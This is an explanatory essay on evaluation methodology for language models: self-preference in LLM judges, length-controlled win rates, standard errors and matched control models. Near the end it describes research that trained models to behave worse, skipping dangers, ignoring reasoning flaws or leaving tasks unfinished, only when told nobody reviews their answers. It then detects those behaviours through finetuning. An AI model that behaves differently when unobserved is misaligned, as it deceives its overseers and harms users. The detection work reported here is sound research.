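The obvious measure compares the first column of figures with the last. It makes Qwen look strongly biased, with a gap of 16 points, and Yi unbiased. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Comparing the first two columns holds the answers fixed and changes the judge, and now Qwen and Yi both show a preference of 7.6 points. (The judge's leniency is not a problem here, because every judge's choices average 50% across the four families.)

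On average, judges favoured models from their own family by 6.7 points. Part of this arises because the other judges also favour their own families. If all four families have the same bias, a same-family judge would differ from a neutral judge by about 5 points. That is still far larger than the gap Awuni and colleagues used for comparison, a median of 1.1 points between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval 2 top ten.

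Human verdicts on a sample of the pairs did not account for the preference. Familiarity may explain much of it, because judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable per token. Adjusting for this predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61%, but this does not show that familiarity caused the preference.

### How much is really self-preference?

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) uses a different control. It considers questions where the judge's own answer is wrong or worse than a reference model's. Earlier studies counted every vote for the judge's own answer in such cases as self-preference. But a judge that could not solve the problem may be unable to tell which answer is right, and if it guessed, it would choose its own half the time.

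They therefore replaced the judge's answer with a bad answer from another model and asked the judge again. They count as self-preference only the amount by which the original rate exceeds the new one.

| Judge | Test | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH-500 | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
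| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH-500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The raw rates were mostly between 20% and 60%, and a tenth of that is 2 to 6 percentage points, which is similar in size to the result from Awuni and colleagues. Some preferences were large despite the low average, especially in larger models, though the figure for Qwen2.5 72B comes from only 20 questions.

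Open-ended answers have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures their quality with a panel of three outside models. Any bias the panel shares with the judge then counts as quality, which makes the estimate of the judge's self-preference too small.

Newer results are mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for quality. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap, but nearly every judge rated its selections highly. Ansari and colleagues did find self-preference in medical evaluation, even in models whose answers rarely ranked first. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced this preference by about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

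In the four-score evaluation, a judge's constant preference for its own model family cancels if the untuned and tuned models both belong to that family. But if the developer tuned the model on medical answers that the judge had written, the tuned model's medical answers would become more familiar to the judge, while its travel answers might not. The double difference would then count that familiarity as an improvement.

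### Length-controlled win rates

Evaluators can also try to remove a bias by regression. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the length-controlled win rates that Zheng and colleagues reported for ExPO. To compare a model with the baseline model, a simple version of the method fits

log-odds of winning = θ + φ × (difference in length)

and reports the win rate at a difference of zero. If θ is 0.2, φ is 0.5 per hundred words and the model's answers are 200 words longer, the log-odds are 1.2. The raw win rate is 77% and the length-controlled one is 55%.

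The adjustment treats every effect associated with length as bias. But suppose the extra words include warnings and steps that users need, and only 0.2 of the 0.5 per hundred words is the judge's bias toward length. The remaining 0.3 is merit, which adds 0.6 for 200 words. The fair log-odds are then 0.8, for a win rate of 69%, so the raw figure is too high and the controlled one is too low. Xu and colleagues proved that we cannot determine from the judge's choices alone how much of φ is bias and how much is merit.

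Length is what economists call a bad control, because alignment, the treatment here, often changes it. Roth and colleagues warn against adjusting for anything that the treatment can change. InternLM2 20B lost three-quarters of its gain from ExPO after the length correction, and some of that lost gain may have been real improvement.

The regression also needs both long and short answers from each model. If a model never writes a short answer, its win rate at the baseline's length is an extrapolation. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval does not check for this, and suggests prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers.

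### Standard errors

Suppose scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 2 and each of the four cells contains 400 answers. Each average then has a standard error of 2/√400 = 0.1. If the four averages are independent, their variances add, so the double difference has a standard error of √4 × 0.1 = 0.2. Halving it to match the 0.1 of a single average would take four times as many answers in every cell.

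Using the same prompts for both models reduces the standard error without requiring more prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends computing the standard error from the difference on each question, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models and this shared difficulty cancels. If the two models' scores on the same prompts correlate at 0.75, each change has a standard error of 0.07 and the double difference has one of 0.1. The 95% confidence interval around 0.8 then shrinks from 0.4–1.2 to 0.6–1.0. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing in general, since it adds power "for free".

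Pairing does not help if the evaluator overestimates how much independent information the data contain. Ten questions about the same passage provide less information than ten unrelated ones, so Miller also gives a clustered version of the formula. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error of 0.2 in the unpaired example were 50% too small, the correct value would be 0.4, and the estimate of 0.8 would only just be significant.

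Comparing many models also increases the risk of finding a false difference. Six models form 15 pairs, so even if all six were equally good, a 5% test on each pair would produce 0.75 false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's formulas to any number of models and recommends correcting for multiple comparisons as well as pairing the questions.

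These standard errors describe one tuned model, however many prompts an evaluator uses. They don't measure how much the result would vary if the developer repeated the training. Roth and colleagues advise calculating uncertainty at the level where researchers assign the treatment. Here that level is the training run, and a single tuned model provides only one run.

### What a good control model shares

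The best control model gets the same training as the treated model, except for the part under study. Our developer could tune a second copy of the original model on the same number of answers in the same warm style, but about subjects unrelated to medicine or travel. Suppose this copy scores 6.9 on medical prompts and 7.1 on travel prompts. These scores are 0.9 and 0.6 higher than the untuned model's, so the double difference is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which measures the extra reward for warmth on medical prompts. Subtracting this from 0.8 leaves 0.5, the true improvement when the style bonus is 0.9 on medical prompts.

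The untuned model's scores cancel in this calculation, which reduces to

(7.4 − 7.1) − (6.9 − 7.1) = 0.5

So the evaluator can leave out the untuned model and compare the two tuned copies directly. This still assumes that the judge likes both copies' styles equally on each kind of prompt, which is more plausible for two warm models than for a warm model and a plain one.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* uses matched controls. The researchers trained five copies of Qwen3 8B, each with a different hidden behaviour, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning or leaving out an obvious danger. The behaviour appears only when the system prompt indicates that nobody reviews the answers. Each copy has a control trained from the same base model with the same settings and user prompts, but always on good answers. The controls' training data also included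 the system prompts about missing review, so those prompts alone cannot explain a difference between a copy and its control.

Ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to distinguish the models with a hidden behaviour from their controls. The researchers then trained 5% of each model's parameters on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour ended up showing it more strongly than its control. Since both started from similar scores, the gap between their final scores is close to a difference-in-differences. It removes the effects of the judge's leniency and of whatever makes the behaviour easy for any Qwen3 8B to learn.

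The controls were not a perfect match because they had about half as many training examples (roughly 3,600 against 7,200), and the extra training might have made the other models quicker to change. A second experiment helps to rule this out. The researchers trained each of the five models on all five behaviours, so that models with almost equal amounts of earlier training served as controls for one another. Four of the five readily learned their own hidden behaviour but not the others. The exception was laziness (leaving a task half finished), which all five struggled to learn.

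Public models rarely come with a matched control. To test whether Gemma 3 27B has a hidden tendency to express distress, researchers compared it with Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, which differ from it in architecture, training data and other ways. To correct for some of these differences, they divided each model's score by its score after training with no limit on the number of trained parameters. They also trained Gemma on two unrelated behaviours, answering in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, and found that it needed fewer trained parameters to learn to express distress.

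Comparing Gemma with Qwen and OLMo doesn't rule out that Gemma learns any new behaviour faster, and comparing distress with Greek doesn't rule out that distress is easier for any model to learn. Training Qwen and OLMo on the Greek and bird examples as well would test both explanations, because a double difference removes a model's general speed of learning and a behaviour's general difficulty.
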